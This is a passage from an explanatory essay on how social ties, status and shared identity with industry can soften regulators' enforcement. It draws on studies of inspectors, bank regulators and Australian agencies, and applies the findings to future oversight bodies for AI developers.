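# How social ties with industry can weaken a regulator's enforcement, and the remedies proposed for AI oversight bodies

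## What is adversarial enforcement, and in what ways can a regulator lose it?

A regulator is a public body that holds companies to rules, such as a bank supervisor, a mines inspectorate or a food safety agency. Most of its contact with companies is routine and fairly friendly, but it occasionally has to act against a company's wishes. Adversarial enforcement is enforcement in which officials are ready to do this by investigating, sanctioning or publicly contradicting the company. For example, they might stop a production line, seek a fine or tell the public that the company's account of an accident is wrong.

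Regulators can lose that readiness in several ways. Officials may take bribes, depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, answer to politicians who want the companies to prosper, or get to know the people who run them. Some argue that acquaintance alone is enough to soften enforcement, without any bribe or conscious favour, because officials find it hard to punish people they know, like and resemble. This argument is relevant to AI oversight bodies, the public institutes or offices that governments have begun to set up to test, supervise or enforce rules on AI developers, because the specialists who can do that work are few and often know one another.

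### From the rule to the penalty

A regulator takes several steps before it fines a company. Officials choose which sites to visit, inspect them and decide what to record. They warn the company, agree on a deadline for fixing the problem and return to check. If the company hasn't fixed it, or if the danger is serious, they issue a formal order or go to court.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which polices safety at work, uses stronger enforcement steps less often. In the year to March 2025, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), its staff completed over 13,200 inspections and issued over 4,400 formal notices, about 1,200 of which stopped work that put people at risk of death or serious injury. They completed 246 prosecutions, roughly one for every 54 inspections. That ratio is only a rough guide, since a prosecution can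 start from an accident rather than an inspection and can take years to finish.

At each step somebody has discretion to decide whether to investigate, what to record or which sanction to seek. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in 1969 that rules could confine this discretion. Julia Black doubts this in *Managing Discretion* (2001), a review of fieldwork on inspectors. Someone has to interpret even a precise rule and apply it to the facts, and a very long rulebook can give an inspector more freedom because nobody can check everything in it.

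Inspectors' share of this freedom matters most, because a prosecutor sees only the cases that an inspector chose to write up. If inspectors become lenient, a later reviewer will find no file on the cases they did not write up.

These judgements are loose. Inspectors often tolerate incomplete compliance for a while, and they judge whether a company is well-meaning or malicious from its past record, its managers' attitude and similar signs. Some have guessed what a company could afford from the size of the cars in its car park. Black also cites a study in which officers who preferred to cooperate tended to blame breaches on causes that cooperation could fix. Their preference for cooperation may have shaped their explanations.

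### Deterrence and compliance

Researchers usually describe two opposite styles of enforcement. Under a deterrence style, officials look for past breaches and seek to punish them. Under a compliance style, officials try to stop the harm by explaining, persuading and bargaining, and they keep sanctions for companies that still refuse to comply. Agencies fall at many points between the two. *Enforcement concepts and strategies in the EU* (Van der Heijden and Batura, 2022) adds mixed strategies such as responsive regulation, in which officials begin with persuasion and escalate when it fails.

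*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (John Scholz, 1984) gives good reasons not to treat the compliance style as weakness. A general rule suits the average plant at best, so an inspector who enforces every line may cite trivial breaches and miss a serious hazard that no rule covers. Scholz describes a Californian manufacturer that persuaded the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber required by law. The agency accepted the change, which made the air cleaner and saved the company millions of dollars.

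But a company can also lie about the oil. Scholz illustrates the problem with partly invented figures, loosely based on two Californian pollution cases. Each cell gives the yearly cut in pollution, which the agency wants high, and the company's yearly cost, which the company wants low.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies in good faith** | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
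| **Company evades** | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

The agency does better by being strict whatever the company does. Strictness yields 125 tons instead of 100 if the company complies, and 75 instead of 50 if it evades. Evasion likewise always costs the company $1 million less than good faith. So if the two sides meet only once and each chooses sensibly, they end up with 75 tons and $3 million, although both would have preferred 100 tons and $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

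However, regulators and companies usually deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation. In Scholz's model, this requires the agency to punish cheating and then forgive a company that reforms, and the company to care enough about later encounters to pass up a quick gain. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would never obey, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was convincing.

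A compliance style can therefore be a deliberate and sensible choice, but it works only with a believable threat behind it. Because adversarial enforcement is defined as a readiness, an agency may have it while prosecuting only twice a year, or lack it while issuing hundreds of small fines. This makes its loss hard to see from outside. HSE reports, for instance, that 91% of dutyholders (employers and others who have duties under safety law) thought the outcome of a visit was proportionate to the risks, but both a well-run compliance regulator and a timid one would get a figure like that.

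Some agencies never had this readiness. John Braithwaite and colleagues studied 101 Australian regulators in the 1980s and classed most of them as "token enforcers", whose staff made perfunctory visits and occasionally imposed perfunctory sanctions. In Black's summary, these agencies were not adversarial, but industry had not captured them either, because they mattered too little for any company to bother.

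### Regulatory capture

Scholars use the term regulatory capture when companies cause regulation to weaken to their benefit. The usual test is whether industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply this test to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, and note that it excludes influence that does not harm the public and policy failures in which industry played no part.

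Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard for diagnosing capture. They require evidence of a repeated shift away from the public interest, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, because they think observers allege capture far too easily.

Either version is hard to satisfy, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions and collected 14 distinct goals for regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. Intent is even harder to establish, especially with social ties. If an inspector goes easy on a friend at a company who never asked for it, the company gains and the public loses, but this is not capture on Carpenter and Moss's test because nobody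 at the company intended it. Wei and colleagues' account is broader and includes companies that merely take advantage of existing social dynamics. The looser definition is more useful for studying friendship. It treats regulation as captured when the regulated industry's influence repeatedly turns it from the public interest towards the industry's own.

Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter (2014) call capture strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and weak when regulation still helps but helps less than it could. They suspect weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. Opinions differ on how serious capture is in AI policy. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy was captured, while *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) urges policymakers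 and the public to treat the problem as an emergency.

Influence can reach an official by a material, informational or social route. The classic account of the material route is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler. It argues that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, giving political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions in return. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) The industries Stigler described mostly wanted more regulation, to keep competitors out. Companies that want less can use the same means, and they can also influence officials through bribes, the prospect of a well-paid job, pressure on the regulator's budget or the threat of an expensive lawsuit. Moss and Carpenter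 think that openly buying influence is the exception in the United States and that unspoken deals are more typical.

A regulator can lose adversarial enforcement through information, because it often knows only what companies choose to reveal. In 9 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held, experts named the management of information as an important channel of influence on AI policy, and in 15 they named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss at all. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics. This dependence is not necessarily sinister. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has argued that in very complex fields, a result that leans towards industry may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it alone.

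A regulator can also lose adversarial enforcement through shared identity, status and relationships with industry, even when no one pays its officials and they have all the facts. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. An affected official may sincerely believe that a decision was neutral. A closely related idea is the sociologist Donald Black's relational distance, which measures how little two parties share in each other's lives. Black predicted that people use formal law less as that distance shrinks.

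In practice, the ways a regulator can lose adversarial enforcement overlap. When an AI company hires the official who drafted the rules, the official's former colleagues see what their own next job might pay. They also have an old friend at the company who knows exactly what the agency doesn't know.

### One missing test

A hypothetical case shows why it is worth distinguishing the routes. Suppose the law requires AI developers to run a set of safety tests before releasing a model. An inspector checks one company's records and finds a test missing, though the model is already on sale. She could seek a fine or order the company to withdraw the model. Instead, she writes that one result is outstanding, gives the company three months and closes the inspection.

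The inspector may be hoping for a job at the company, or her agency may depend on fees that the company could take elsewhere. The company's engineers may have told her that the test was redundant, and she had no way to check. Perhaps she did check and they were right, because another test covers the same hazard. A minister may have told the agency not to embarrass a company the government is courting. Or she may have once spent four years at the desk next to the company's head of safety and been unwilling to name that person in a formal notice.

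Her note reads the same in all five cases, and a critic who saw only the note might call each one capture. If the agreement was honest, the public has lost nothing and there is no capture. Political orders may or may not count as capture, depending on who influenced the minister. Many people regard the Minerals Management Service, which American officials dismantled after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, as a model of capture. According to work cited by Moss and Carpenter, industry did put pressure on the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it conflicting aims. Leniency can also result from social ties outside the regulator. British inspectors told researchers that they hesitated to prosecute partly because local magistrates were farmers or businessmen themselves, or mixed socially with the defendants.

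The remedy depends on the cause. If money is behind the note, officials' incentives need to change. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators and wanted their rewards separated from their services to industry. Limits on later employment and a budget the company cannot control follow the same logic. These measures don't help an inspector who cannot tell whether a test is redundant. She needs expert colleagues and access to the company's data, and Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. If a minister phones to pressure her, she needs legal independence. If she honestly agrees with the company, no remedy is needed, and a rule that forced her to punish it anyway would remove the flexibility that produced cleaner air in California.

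When an inspector has a friend at a company she regulates, the obvious remedies are to rotate inspectors between companies, take officials off cases that involve a friend, or pass the file to someone who has never met the people in it. Higher pay, better data and legal independence would not change the friendship. Passing the file to a stranger also helps because the inspector may not know her own reason for being lenient. She will have a technical argument for leniency, which she may well believe, and the simplest way to test it is to see whether a stranger with the same file reaches the same decision.

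## Why might enforcing a rule against a friend feel like betrayal?

Suppose the missing safety test went unpunished because the inspector did not want to name her old colleague in a formal notice. The argument that this kind of reluctance weakens enforcement has five steps:

1. Officials form relationships with people who work at the companies they regulate.
2. Relationships like these carry duties of loyalty.
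3. A sanction breaks those duties, and it costs the official standing among people whom both sides know.
4. Officials have enough discretion to let a case go.
5. So officials never open some cases that they would have opened against a stranger.

An official can be honest and still go through all five steps. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014), in *Corruption in the Context of Moral Trade-offs*, point out that people who act corruptly may be choosing between two things they value, fairness to everyone and loyalty to their own group, rather than between right and wrong.

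There is little doubt that regulators have relationships with people in the industries they oversee, some of which began before the job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, quotes an employee of the Minerals Management Service in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where almost all the offshore inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms: "Some of these people, they've been friends with all their life." Other relationships form through the work. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the American derivatives regulator, said it had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 percent of them with large institutions or corporations. There is also little doubt that officials have discretion over enforcement. It is less clear whether knowing someone creates a duty strong enough to change an official's decision, and how often it does.

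### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak wanted to explain why American bank regulators sided with the banks so consistently in the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Many of them seem to have sincerely believed that looser rules were good for the public. He calls the process cultural because it works through unstated shared understandings, and capture because the industry can end up with the same rules that bribery would have bought. He thinks officials are more likely to adopt a position if its advocate belongs to a group they identify with, has higher status than they do, or moves in their social circle. He supports each claim with experiments from psychology and economics.

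For identity, the usual method is to sort strangers into groups at random or by some trivial trait and then have them deal with each other for money. In one study that Kwak cites, by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and were less likely to punish them. Researchers have found similar effects in real groups. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although chance had decided who went where. (Platoon members also get to know each other, so friendship may explain part of that result.)

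Bank regulators had reasons to feel that they and the bankers were one group. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so regulators and lobbyists were often at different points in the same career. Kwak recounts that in 2010, staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency to protect bank customers, visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for a bank regulator.

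Status can be just as arbitrary. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave people a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but effectively at random. The participants then played a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Stars received better offers. People also copy those they admire, even on subjects where the admired person has no special knowledge. In finance, regulators who could not follow the new statistical models of risk had to choose between a crude old rule and a theory that famous economists supported. Kwak accepts that such support may be good evidence that a theory is right, but he worries that the prestige of agreeing with famous economists also influences regulators.

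To illustrate the influence of relationships, Kwak quotes Steve Randy Waldman, a finance blogger who attended a meeting at the US Treasury in November 2009. Waldman was flattered by the invitation and left with more sympathy for the officials. "In other words, I have been corrupted, a little," he wrote. He explained that people resist plainly immoral choices but are more easily corrupted when an abstract duty conflicts with ordinary kindness towards someone they have met. Kwak went to a similar meeting the following March and reports that the guests got nothing of material value except cookies. Waldman describes a change in his feelings and doesn't say that he wrote anything differently afterwards. Still, he noticed that change after one meeting, and an inspector may see the same safety manager every month for years.

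Behaviour seems to depend on who is watching and how often. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers behind her, who could see her work, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. When college students played a trust game, the amount one player returned to the other depended partly on how closely they were connected socially.

Each of these influences can act without the others. Kwak imagines an agency employee who meets an investment bank's lawyer. The lawyer went to the same law school, earns several times as much and has children at the same school as hers. The employee might identify strongly as a civil servant and against the bank, yet still see the lawyer regularly because of the children. She might also defer to a celebrated economist she has never met, or trust a fellow graduate who is a stranger and earns no more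 than she does. The experiments separate the influences too. The people Chen and Li sorted into groups had no shared history, the quiz stars were not friends of the people who made them generous offers, and the cashiers all did the same job.

Only some of this is about betrayal. Deferring to a star comes from doubting one's own judgement, and an awestruck official could fine the company without feeling disloyal. Most of Kwak's account is about how officials come to share an industry's view of what is good for the public. But the inspector with the former colleague may think the company is wrong and still find it hard to act. Psychologists have studied that situation more directly, although mostly with members of the public rather than officials.

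### Reporting a friend

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked people recruited online how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from taking $1 from a restaurant's tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner. Participants answered for each offence four times, imagining the offender as a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close relative, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). In each of three experiments, the average score across all seven offences fell as the offender became closer to the participant.

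| Participants | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 5.32 | 5.02 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| 142 | 5.42 | 5.16 | 4.31 | 4.00 |
| 151 | 5.23 | 4.89 | 4.09 | 3.74 |

Close friendship lowered the score by 0.84 to 1.14 points, while acquaintance lowered it by only 0.26 to 0.34. Most officials are probably acquaintances of the people they inspect. If the pattern carries over to regulators, the friendliness that comes from repeated visits would weaken enforcement a little, and a shared past like the inspector's would weaken it about three or four times as much.

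In the two larger experiments, Waytz and colleagues had participants write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who had praised justice were then more willing to report offenders than those who had praised loyalty, scoring 4.98 against 4.47 in one experiment and 4.67 against 4.30 in the other. The essays changed the scores for friends and relatives but hardly changed those for strangers, as one would expect if loyalty holds people back from reporting.

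These offences were imagined, so the researchers also asked 135 people about a real occasion when someone they knew had done wrong and they could have reported it. Those who had reported the person rated fairness 7.98 out of 10 as a reason for their decision and loyalty 4.72, while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty 7.55 and fairness 4.51. Hindsight may have distorted how people described their motives.

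In a final experiment, which came closer to a real sanction, Waytz and colleagues had 157 online workers write about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then showed them a sloppy piece of work that a previous worker had supposedly done. Participants could recommend blocking that worker from future studies and say whether the worker had broken the site's rules. On a 7-point scale combining the two responses, those who had written about fairness averaged 4.36 and those who had written about loyalty averaged 3.72. The previous worker was a stranger, so the only loyalty involved was to people who did the same kind of work. Officials who share a profession with the people they examine could feel that loyalty even with no friends among them.

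Some evidence also supports the idea that enforcing a rule could damage the inspector's standing. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) review studies in which people who spoke out against questionable behaviour were often denigrated by those who had taken part in it. For the inspector, the likely critics are former colleagues still at the company who let the missing safety test pass. She would personally lose their good opinion, while the benefit of a sanction would be spread across the public.

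*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports 10 studies, with 2,847 participants, of what people do when an authority asks them directly about someone else's wrongdoing. In the first, described in *When people close to us behave immorally, we are inclined to protect* (Warren, 2019), participants named nine people they knew, from distant acquaintances such as a postal worker to a romantic partner. They imagined seeing each one commit a crime, from an illegal download to a burglary, and said whether they would tell the truth or claim to know nothing if a police officer asked. They were more likely to expect to lie for someone close to them than for a distant acquaintance.

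In three further studies, participants generally rated a crime as equally immoral whoever had committed it, although the researchers had thought people might see a friend's crime as less bad. In *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Sowden reports that people thought lying served both their own interests and their friend's, and said they would punish the friend themselves. Five later experiments with 2,170 people found the same preference. According to *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026), people want less punishment by authorities for someone close to them, but are more ready to confront and punish that person privately.

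An inspector with the same instinct would call her friend, say that the missing test is a disgrace and insist that the company run it by Friday. This could well work, and it is hard to distinguish from the compliance style of enforcement. The difference is that a stranger at another company would have received a formal letter, which the next inspector could read.

Some studies find that people judge a friend's wrongdoing as harshly as a stranger's, but others don't. In the four studies of *When the Ones We Love Misbehave*, which covered both daily and imagined events, participants judged close others more leniently and had less wish to punish them. So an inspector could sincerely think a friend's breach is minor, or know it is serious and keep it private. Having a second official reread the file would help with a breach she recorded as minor, but not with a phone call she never wrote down.

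All these participants were private citizens who weren't paid to report crimes. Reporting is part of an inspector's job, and her friend knows it, so she may feel less disloyal than they did. But people tend to overestimate how bravely they will act. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* (Misch, Over and Carpenter, 2018) cites an experiment in which a large majority of people predicted that they would report an unethical request, but only a small minority did so when they faced one.

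### An illustration with ten findings

A simple model shows which cases would go missing. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an inspection produces ten findings, with severity from 1 to 10. Opening a case takes effort, which the official counts as 2. If she knows the people involved, it also has a relationship cost, which covers both the disloyalty and the awkwardness afterwards. She opens a case when

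severity > effort + relationship cost.

With no relationship cost, she opens a case for each of the eight findings with severity above 2. With a relationship cost of 3, she opens cases only for the five findings above 5, those from 6 to 10. She drops the middling findings, with severity 3, 4 and 5.

Someone who looked only at the cases she opened would struggle to notice anything wrong. Their average severity rises from 6.5 to 8, so she appears to be concentrating on the most serious problems, as a good inspector with little time would. This can happen without her ever deciding to favour anyone, if she judges one case after another not quite worth opening.

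But the model treats the relationship cost as the same for every finding. Weidman and colleagues found that people protected close others most when the acts were most serious. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, count about 25 experiments with nearly 9,000 people in which participants protected those close to them. They report that the effect was largest for severe wrongs, at 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as large. That makes sense if people think about what their friend stands to lose, since a prosecution could end the friend's career while a warning letter is only a nuisance.

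Children also show this pattern, in what they do as well as what they say. Misch and colleagues gave 96 five-year-olds a green or yellow scarf and let them watch two puppets, from their own colour group or the other, steal gemstones from a purse. The children told on both groups equally often when the puppets took one stone out of ten, but were significantly less likely to tell on their own group than on the other when the puppets took nine.

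What this does to the ten findings depends on how fast the relationship cost rises.

| Relationship cost | Findings she opens | Findings lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 10 | none |
| 3 for every finding | 6 to 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Half the severity | 5 to 10 | 3, 4 |
| Nothing up to severity 4, then 2 for each point above it | 3, 4, 5 | 6 to 10 |

If the sense of betrayal grows more slowly than the severity of the violation, a regulator will still report her friend's worst violations but drop the moderate ones. If it grows faster, she will pursue her friend over small violations and let the serious ones go, which is much more alarming.

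The experiments show that the gap between people's willingness to report strangers and friends widens as the offence gets worse. Even so, the scores that Waytz and colleagues collected suggest that people become more willing to report a friend as severity increases. Among participants who had just written in praise of loyalty, the average willingness to report across all four relationships was 2.91 for using and selling marijuana and 6.33 for a fatal stabbing. Even if all of them had given strangers and acquaintances the maximum score of 7 for the stabbing, friends and relatives would still have averaged at least 5.66. These participants would therefore have been much more willing to report a friend for killing someone than for selling a drug. This fits a sense of betrayal that grows more slowly than the severity of the offence.

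Relying on this is a little risky, since murder is an extreme case and the serious crimes in the other experiments were things like burglary, blackmail and assault. Forbes, who worked on the study of leniency towards loved ones, told Neuroscience News in *We Are More Forgiving When People Close to Us Misbehave* that the team had not examined extremely severe acts, and thought such acts would strain the relationship more. Grave breaches are also harder to keep private in an agency than in an experiment. If a refinery catches fire, other officials, journalists and the injured will want to know what the inspector saw. The better guess for most regulators is therefore that they lose middling cases. The worst row of the table becomes more plausible where only one or two people know about a serious finding and they are friends of the person responsible for it.

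### Other loyalties

An inspector has ties to people besides her friends at the company. She may know workers who would be hurt if the violation continued, and she has colleagues who expect her to do her share of the unpleasant work. Loyalty to them would push her towards a sanction. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowing is partly a choice between loyalties, and that people may find it easier when reminded of the wider groups they belong to.

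Comparisons between countries suggest that in some places the duty to a friend doesn't outweigh the duty to everybody else. Baldwin and colleagues asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people how willing they would be to protect an offender when questioned by a police officer. On a 6-point scale, Americans averaged 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant. Japanese participants averaged 3.56 and 3.15, so closeness mattered in both countries but much less in Japan. Japanese participants were also more likely than Americans to say that telling the officer was the loyal thing to do.

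Kwak agrees that relationships need not favour industry in principle. He thinks they did in finance, because regulators shared more of their social lives with banks and their lawyers than with bank customers, and because consumer groups lacked the staff to keep visiting regulators month after month. Environmental groups, however, can sometimes match companies' contact with regulators. Which side relationships favour therefore depends on whom officials meet, and the argument about friendship is weakest where officials see victims as often as managers.

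Professional identity may also be stronger than friendship. Kwak draws on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argue that people get satisfaction from behaving as members of their group should. Someone who joined the Environmental Protection Agency to protect the environment will feel true to herself when she fines a polluter. In an interview with the online magazine ProMarket, Kwak contrasted regulators like her with bank regulators before the crisis, who saw their mission as protecting banks and keeping capital flowing, and so felt that they and the banks were working together.

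The essay experiments give a rough idea of how much a reminder of duty can do. Among the 142 participants, the gap between reporting a stranger and reporting a friend was 1.41 points for those who had written in favour of loyalty and 0.83 for those who had written in favour of justice. In the repeat with 151 people, it was 1.33 and 0.95. The gap was therefore 30 to 40 percent smaller in the justice group. Waytz and colleagues had no group that wrote about something neutral, so it isn't clear whether the justice essay narrowed the gap or the loyalty essay widened it. A career in an agency with a strong sense of purpose ought to have more effect than a few sentences, but only if that purpose includes confronting companies. An official who sees herself as the steward of a promising industry could go easy on it and feel that she was doing her job well.

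### Can anyone prove it?

Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. Officials always have other reasons for what they do, some of them good, and social influence works best on beliefs that already have a respectable argument behind them. A laboratory researcher can pair one person with a friend and another with a stranger and hold everything else fixed, but this is hardly possible with a regulator.

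The example that Kwak (2016) finds most convincing in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* shows how hard it is to tell sympathy from legal judgment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, investigated Abacus, a mortgage deal that the bank Goldman Sachs had put together before the 2008 financial crisis. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue the bank's senior executives, but others at the agency opposed him. Kwak points to an email in which Reid Muoio, who led the SEC's team on complex mortgage securities, described the people involved in such cases as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy for people Muoio saw as being like himself. But he admits he can't judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case, and a lawyer who expected to lose it would also have advised against bringing it. The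 email is evidence of sympathy for a whole class of defendants, but it doesn't show that Muoio knew any of them.

Politics, rather than friendship, may explain much of the leniency towards banks. In *Incentives and Ideology*, Kwak (2014) himself argues that the political system as a whole made the major decisions, and that presidents of both parties, Congress and the heads of the agencies all believed lightly regulated markets were good for the economy. He says officials had room to do favours only "at the margin", as when the Office of Thrift Supervision let the bank IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was. Friendship with industry staff is a poor explanation for a law that passes the Senate by 90 votes to 8, but a more plausible one for small decisions about a single company, which outsiders seldom see.

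A single lenient decision will nearly always have an innocent explanation. A researcher with several hundred decisions can check whether officials with ties to a company treat it more gently than officials without ties do for similar breaches.

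## Do regulators who are close to an industry punish it less?

Some do. American patent examiners approve more applications from firms they may later work for, and Chinese government auditors report less wrongdoing in the places they come from. The evidence that whole agencies enforce less strictly because they know an industry well is older and weaker, and company size may explain much of it. But some studies find that officials who later leave for industry are tougher than their colleagues.

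The studies below all use stand-ins for friendship that researchers can look up, such as how often an inspector visits, where an auditor grew up or where a lawyer works next. Each stand-in also reflects things other than friendship.

### Ninety-six Australian agencies

The criminologists Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) used court records to check Donald Black's prediction about relational distance in *Of Manners Gentle*, the Australian study that identified the "token enforcers". They got usable interviews from 96 of the agencies they approached, which ranged from the Reserve Bank to city food inspectors. For each agency they coded 127 characteristics, including the number of convictions it had won in the three years to July 1984. A third of the agencies had not prosecuted anybody in the three years before the interview.

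They used the raw number of convictions rather than a rate per company. They reasoned that every agency faces more offences than it could ever take to court, so the number reflects the agency's policy rather than how many offences there are to prosecute. For example, one survey had found that 32 percent of petrol pumps in the Australian Capital Territory gave motorists short measure, and the territory had two weights and measures inspectors.

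Most of the explanations Grabosky and Braithwaite tested failed. Agencies in states with a long history of conservative government were no softer, and agencies with enormous legal powers were no tougher. It also made no difference whether an agency was old or new, or whether head office or the inspectors made the decisions. Relational distance explained enforcement much better. They measured it in four indirect ways, and on all four the closer agencies prosecuted less.

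| Measure of closeness | Closer agencies: median convictions | More distant agencies: median convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies regulated | 0 (50 or fewer) | 30.5 (over 1,000) |
| Range of industries | 2.5 (one industry) | 10.5 (several) |
| Same inspectors regularly dealing with the same companies | 0.5 (yes) | 15.0 (no) |
| Inspectors who had worked in industry | 1.5 (over half) | 10.0 (under a quarter) |

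None of the nine agencies that regulated 50 or fewer companies prosecuted at all. The median was 55.5 convictions among the 35 agencies that regulated more than 1,000 companies in several industries and whose inspectors did not deal regularly with the same companies. Medians suit these figures better than averages because many agencies convicted nobody, while a few convicted thousands of defendants (one won 9,631 convictions).

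Large agencies win more convictions because they have more staff, so Grabosky and Braithwaite recalculated the figures per 100 employees. The effect of inspectors' industry backgrounds disappeared. Agencies staffed mostly from industry had almost the same median rate as the others, which is evidence against blaming soft enforcement on hiring from companies. The effect of regular contact became much larger. Agencies with regular contact had 0.4 convictions per 100 staff, against 37.0 for the others.

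Grabosky and Braithwaite then looked at company size. Sixteen agencies, including the Reserve Bank, the life insurance commissioner and several mines departments, regulated mainly large companies. These agencies had a median of 0.2 convictions per 100 staff, compared with 33.0 for the rest. When the researchers separated them out, the effect of regular contact disappeared too.

| Companies regulated | Regular contact: median convictions per 100 staff | No regular contact: median convictions per 100 staff |
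|---|---|---|
| Small or mixed in size | 35.5 (20 agencies) | 37.0 (48 agencies) |
| Mostly large | 0.2 (16 agencies) | no such agencies |

Among agencies that regulated small companies or a mix of sizes, repeated contact with the same people made almost no difference to how much they punished. The effect can't be determined for agencies that regulated large companies, because all of them were in regular contact with those companies, so there were no more distant agencies to compare them with.

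Regulators' leniency towards big companies might come from familiarity or from caution about a rich opponent. The Trade Practices Commission, the one agency with a clear policy of putting offences by big business first, had recently challenged Australia's largest transport companies. It lost, faced legal costs larger than its annual budget and decided not to appeal. Officials may also have believed that big companies deserved less attention. In the interviews, 60 percent of respondents thought large companies were more likely to comply with the law, and only 3 percent thought small ones were. Black's theory also predicts leniency towards the powerful, since he argued that law falls more heavily on people and organisations of lower rank. His theory could therefore be right even if friendship had little to do with the leniency.

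Grabosky and Braithwaite thought both explanations were probably partly true. They gave the example of the chief inspector of coal mines in Queensland, who never prosecuted the big mining companies. He might have feared the political consequences. Or his inspectors, who were professional peers of the mine managers and met them regularly, might have been able to persuade the managers to fix problems and not wanted to spoil that by prosecuting.

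Agencies that regulated few companies prosecuted less, even after controlling for the size of the agency and of the companies. The effect of regulating a single industry weakened but remained. Among agencies whose companies were small or of mixed size, those regulating a single industry had 22.5 convictions per 100 staff, compared with 37.3 for the others.

The number of companies is one of the least personal of the four measures of closeness. An agency that oversees 30 companies will know them all, but it may also prosecute less because it has only 30 possible defendants. The argument that even a few companies can commit practically unlimited offences is more convincing for petrol pumps than for life insurers. Grabosky and Braithwaite declined to judge whether closeness was good or bad, because an inspector with an ongoing relationship may achieve more through give-and-take than a stranger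 would by going to court. Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, likewise thinks researchers should stop name-calling and find out when a close relationship serves the public and when it undermines it.

A regulator of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would oversee a few large companies in one industry and constantly meet the same people. Australian agencies of that kind hardly ever prosecuted anyone, though it is unclear how much of this was due to familiarity.

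### What nursing-home inspectors thought and what they did

Comparing agencies hides differences among their staff. Toni Makkai joined Braithwaite to study individual inspectors of Australian nursing homes, and *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) reports that capture took three forms: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the particular problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. An inspector could show one of these without the others, so it made little sense to call a person "captured" in general.

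Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Hoping to get an industry job predicted identification with the industry and sympathy for it, while having come from one predicted neither. If old friendships made inspectors feel part of the industry, we would expect roughly the opposite, because those with the longest shared history would identify with it most.

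But neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their careers explained much about how strictly they enforced the rules. Perhaps inspectors can complain about the standards and still apply them, especially when colleagues are present. It is also possible that attitudes do matter and the researchers' measures of enforcement were too crude to detect it.

Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on an official's situation and is not a lasting trait acquired from a past job, so they considered restrictions on moves to or from industry jobs a flawed policy. But in their data, tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency than softer ones. Over years, such departures can make an inspectorate gentler even if no inspector's views change.

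### Favours or advertisements

Researchers have studied the revolving door far more than friendship, because career moves leave records. Such moves are common. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio traced the work histories of 420,153 people in top corporate positions and found that more than half of the 12,869 firms in their sample had at least one person in such a position who had worked for a US executive agency.

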